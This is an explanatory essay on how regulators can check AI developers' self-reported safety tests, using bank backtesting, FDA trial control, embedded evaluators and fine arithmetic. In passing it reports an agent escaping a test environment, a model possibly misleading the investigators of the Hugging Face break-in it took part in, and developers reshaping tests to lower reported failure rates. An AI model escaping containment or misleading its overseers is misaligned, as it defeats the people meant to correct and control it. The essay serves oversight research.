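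More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 that went further in some respects. According to Jefferson Public Radio, it urged developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest, and to give several groups the same access as the company's own safety staff. An evaluator with editorial control can publish a bad result, which makes it much harder for the developer to bury. If all the groups publish, readers can see how much honest experts disagree about a model, but if the developer decides which groups to quote, it can shop for an opinion as bond issuers did.

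## How can a regulator check numbers it did not produce?

A regulator can check a developer's test of its own model by comparing the result with later events, setting the terms of the test, repeating part of it, or relying on people inside the company. All of these methods depend on information the developer controls, and a developer with something to hide can defeat each of them in a different way.

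### Counting a bank's bad days

Bank supervisors have compared banks' own figures with outcomes since the 1990s. In backtesting, they take the daily loss that a bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred, according to its own risk model, and count the days when the bank lost more. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) sets out the common rule for this check.

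An accurate risk estimate should fail about 2.5 times over 250 trading days, or about a year. A bank with up to four failures, called exceptions, is in the green zone. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, and ten or more put it in the red zone. The bank's capital requirement is its own risk estimate times a multiplier, which rises with the number of exceptions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 rule | Multiplier, current rule |
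|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow (now called amber) | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The committee chose the size of the first increase to correct the likely error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the bank's estimate covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If daily results follow a bell curve, the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss. Multiplying 3 by 1.14 gives about 3.4.

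A bank can also change zones by luck. If the days are independent, the chance that an accurate model has at most four exceptions is the sum, for k from 0 to 4, of

C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The sum is 0.892, so an accurate model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time. A model that is wrong twice as often, on 2% of days, stays green about 44% of the time. Moving the line only trades one error for the other. If the yellow zone began at seven exceptions, just 1.4% of accurate models would leave the green zone, but 76% of the models that are wrong twice as often would stay in it.

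The committee therefore used zones instead of a single pass mark. In the yellow zone, the bank must show that its model is sound or accept a higher multiplier. Supervisors can excuse bad luck but should apply the increase if the bank miscalculated or failed to record its positions. In the red zone, the increase is almost automatic.

*Panel Discussion*, a set of comments on the 1996 rules, criticizes the calculation for assuming that 250 trading days are 250 independent experiments. Bad days tend to come together, so one market crisis can produce several exceptions. The committee accepted that a sudden change in markets could, very rarely, put a good model in the red zone.

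The Basel Committee now lists the 1996 document as superseded, but its current standard, *Internal models approach*, keeps the same zones. The multipliers are lower, but they apply to a different measure of risk, so they don't mean that banks need less capital. The standard also tests each trading desk separately. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year has to use the regulator's standard formula instead of the bank's model. If the bank can't produce a day's loss or estimate, that day counts as an exception, so a bank can't avoid an exception by withholding a figure.

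### Counting a chatbot's failures

Suppose a developer states that its chatbot gives harmful instructions in one conversation in 100,000. If the claim is true, an agency that draws 250,000 real conversations at random should find about 2.5 harmful ones on average. If the agency raises an alarm when it finds five or more, its error rates would be almost the same as a bank supervisor's. It would wrongly accuse an accurate developer 11% of the time and miss a doubled failure rate 44% of the time. If it draws 2.5 million conversations and raises an alarm at 36 or more harmful ones, both error rates fall to about 2%.

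AI regulators could have far more data than bank supervisors, who get only one observation a day. But someone has to find the harmful conversations, whereas a bank's losses appear in its accounts. Incident reports take less work to collect, though nobody knows what share of failures they capture. If reports double, the model may have become worse, or users may have become more willing to complain.

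Raw counts are also hard to interpret. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The figure of 80 is an allegation, and to compare it with a stated failure rate, an agency would need a definition of "loss of control" and the number of tasks the agents attempted.

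Software could check a model's conversations continuously after release. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, argues that a one-off audit can't show whether a model still complies once people use it in unexpected ways. She proposes having AI judges score a model's answers against legal criteria while it is in use. The system would stop sending tasks to a model whose score fell below a minimum, and a person would decide cases where the judges disagreed.

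The judges in her test weren't reliable enough for that job. Four small models assessed 49 sample cases with yes-or-no checklists and agreed with the reference answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Changing the order of the questions cut one judge's agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Dussert chose models small enough to run on a laptop, so larger ones may do better.

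A regulator can test a company's monitor by planting dangerous actions for it to catch. If the company claims that its monitor catches 95% of dangerous actions, an inspector who plants 60 should expect it to miss about three. If the claim is accurate, the monitor would miss eight or more only about 1% of the time. The test works only if the planted actions resemble real ones and the company doesn't know which ones the inspector planted.

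Comparing risk estimates with outcomes does not work for rare catastrophes. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000, but the true chance is 1 in 100. Ten years without a disaster would be 99% likely if the developer were right and 90% likely if it were wrong. At the 1-in-100 rate, regulators would need to watch for about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing even one disaster. They can count near misses instead, such as an agent escaping a test environment, but nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each disaster.

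### Controlling how the company tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets drug companies run their own trials but keeps control over how they run them. A company must submit its trial plan before it gives a new drug to patients, and the agency can stop the trial. The company later submits data on individual patients, which the agency's statisticians can reanalyse.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this combination of required testing and the power to block a product "approval regulation". They argue that the two powers reinforce each other. Companies follow the testing rules because they need the agency's permission, and they have reason to behave well with one drug because they will want approval for the next.

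An equivalent for AI would need several things:

- The developer registers the exact version of the model, with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any change to its parameters.
- Before testing, it files the tasks, tools, number of attempts and scoring rule, and the agency can change them.
- It logs every run, including abandoned ones, in records that it can't alter.
- It gives the agency the complete transcripts as well as the score.
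- The agency can delay release until it has checked them.

Transcripts would help an agency much less if it did not also control the test plan. In the earlier example, a developer cut its chatbot's failure rate from 20% to 0.5% by changing the test. The last change was to count only complete, usable instructions as harmful. An agency with the transcripts could count partial instructions too and bring the figure back to 1%, but it could not recover the 20% because the developer never held the long conversations or tried each request ten times.

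Secret testing can defeat the purpose of registering tests. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug trials are highly visible, partly because hospitals, funders and professional bodies take part. An AI developer, by contrast, can test a model's hacking ability overnight on its own computers, then register an official test once it knows what the result will be. Records of how the company uses its computers might reveal the earlier test, but an inspector would have to know what to look for.

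Carpenter and Ezell have broader doubts about approving AI models the way regulators approve drugs. A drug regulator approves an identifiable molecule and knows many of the ways it could cause harm, such as liver damage. A developer can change a model's tools or safeguards after approval, and researchers have no comparable list of harms or their probabilities. Frontier AI suits approval better in one respect, because the regulator would have few companies to watch. These doubts, like Coglianese and Crum's objection to uniform tests, count less against a fixed test for one specific danger. Such a test would be useful even if the agency couldn't block a release.

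### Repeating some of the tests

A government can also test models itself without repeating every test. Suppose a company reports a 1% failure rate when the true rate is 3%. If an agency reruns 300 questions and investigates after seven or more failures, it will catch the company about 80% of the time. About 3% of the time, it would wrongly investigate a company whose true rate was 1%. Detecting smaller exaggerations takes much larger samples.

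Agencies differ in whether they can require developers to give them access. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to test a developer's model, so it relies on agreements with companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also works with developers through voluntary agreements. Both can download open-weight models without permission, but the developer of a closed model decides whether they get access to it before release and whether they get a version without safeguards.

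The European Union has stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do it, and can request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. The Next Web (2026) reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can trigger an investigation by issuing an alert about a specific risk. The office may not have enough skilled staff to use these powers on several models at once.

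An outside tester can get a different result from the company's even if the company was honest. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled with OpenAI's own memory settings. An agency that re-tests a model for dangerous skills should therefore use the company's best set-up as well as the agency's own.

Re-testing a model before release can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before release, and the danger can depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. An outsider who only sends questions to the finished model can't examine the monitoring or the procedures.

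### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Negotiations followed over what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two unnamed people, reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

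Anthropic announced its first arrangement with this level of access on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes METR as the only evaluator on the highest of three tiers. Groups on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

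A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in detail, which allows a comparison with METR's position at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | A handful of models for six weeks, their private reasoning and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
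| Can the company block publication? | No, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Yes for results on internal-only models; it can also request redactions of non-public information |
| Can the evaluator comment on restrictions? | Yes, including whether redactions were justified | Yes, including which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions |

Transluce says that its access is not "employee-level". It takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. It will give the unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious limit, because the public and other evaluators can't test those models.

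The other OpenAI assessors have different terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months, but that OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons and will choose which employees Apollo may interview. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises come largely from the companies' own announcements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for acting voluntarily, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

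Even generous access can leave evaluators short of time. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site investigating OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. The Next Web reports that they could not rule out that the model they used had misled them, since a version of it had taken part in the incident. An evaluator needs enough people to check a sample of such analysis by hand, and preferably an AI model from a different company.

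Evaluators may also become too friendly with the staff they examine. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that placing auditors alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic compares its arrangement to the way bank supervisors station examiners inside large banks. Those examiners can become just as friendly with staff, but they work for an agency with legal power over the bank, and the bank can't make them leave. A law could give AI evaluators similar protection and require them to rotate between companies.

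Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. This would give a small team a manageable job and reveal claims that are too vague to test. However, a developer could still leave its worst problem out of its claims.

### Reports, whistleblowers and "trust but verify"

Readers can't judge a check unless they know how the evaluator carried it out. A useful report would state the model version, the number of runs, the tools and attempts allowed, the scoring rule, and what information, if any, the company withheld. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Common reporting rules would make it harder to present a weak test as a strong one, though they would not improve the test itself.

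Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time for the company to fix problems before publication. Delaying publication is sensible when a report describes a security flaw that attackers could use, but that is no reason to withhold the finding from a regulator, who could receive the full report immediately.

Employees can reveal what a report omits, such as a test the company ran but never recorded. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.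 California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but its list of recipients does not include private evaluators.

SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that the state is meant to trust companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The disclosures are also meant to give legislators better evidence for later laws.

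Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think the law's effect will depend on early decisions about which companies it covers, how detailed their safety frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report discloses that one contributor has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

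So far the law relies more on trusting developers than on checking their numbers. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, warns that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The state can punish a false statement once it learns of one, but SB 53 doesn't entitle officials to run their own tests on a model. Illinois's annual audits would fill part of this gap.

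### How likely must a fine be?

A company that weighs only money will hide a bad result if the gain exceeds the expected fine. If G is the gain, F the fine and p the chance of having to pay it, hiding the result stops being worthwhile when

p > G ÷ F

For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% would be €600 million. If hiding a result would save the developer €20 million, perhaps by avoiding a short delay, it isn't worth the risk once the chance of the maximum fine exceeds 20 ÷ 600, or 3.3%. If the result would delay a major release and cost €300 million, the chance has to exceed 50%. No fine within the limit can deter a company that stands to gain more than €600 million.

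The next table shows how different checks could raise that chance. It assumes that exposure always leads to the maximum fine and that the employees decide independently whether to report.

| How the hidden result could come out | Chance of a fine | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| An agency re-tests one release in five and catches 80% of hidden results | 16% | €96 million |
| Ten employees know, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it | 10% | €57 million |
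| Ten employees know, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it | 40% | €241 million |
| Re-tests, plus ten employees with a 5% chance each | 50% | €298 million |

Fear among employees can therefore undo much of what an agency gains from re-testing. The assumptions also favor the regulator. If only half of the exposed cases led to a fine, and the average fine were half the maximum, every figure in the last column would fall by three-quarters.

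If the regulator took away the gain as well as imposing the fine, the company would keep G only if nobody found out, and the chance of detection needed to deter it would fall to G ÷ (G + F). For the €300 million result, that is 300 ÷ 900, or 33%. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model could take away the gain if officials used it quickly.

California's penalties are much smaller, at up to $1 million per violation. A company that gained $20 million by hiding a result would profit even if it were certain to be fined, unless the state could prove many violations. Lawsuits and lost customers would have to provide the rest of the deterrent.
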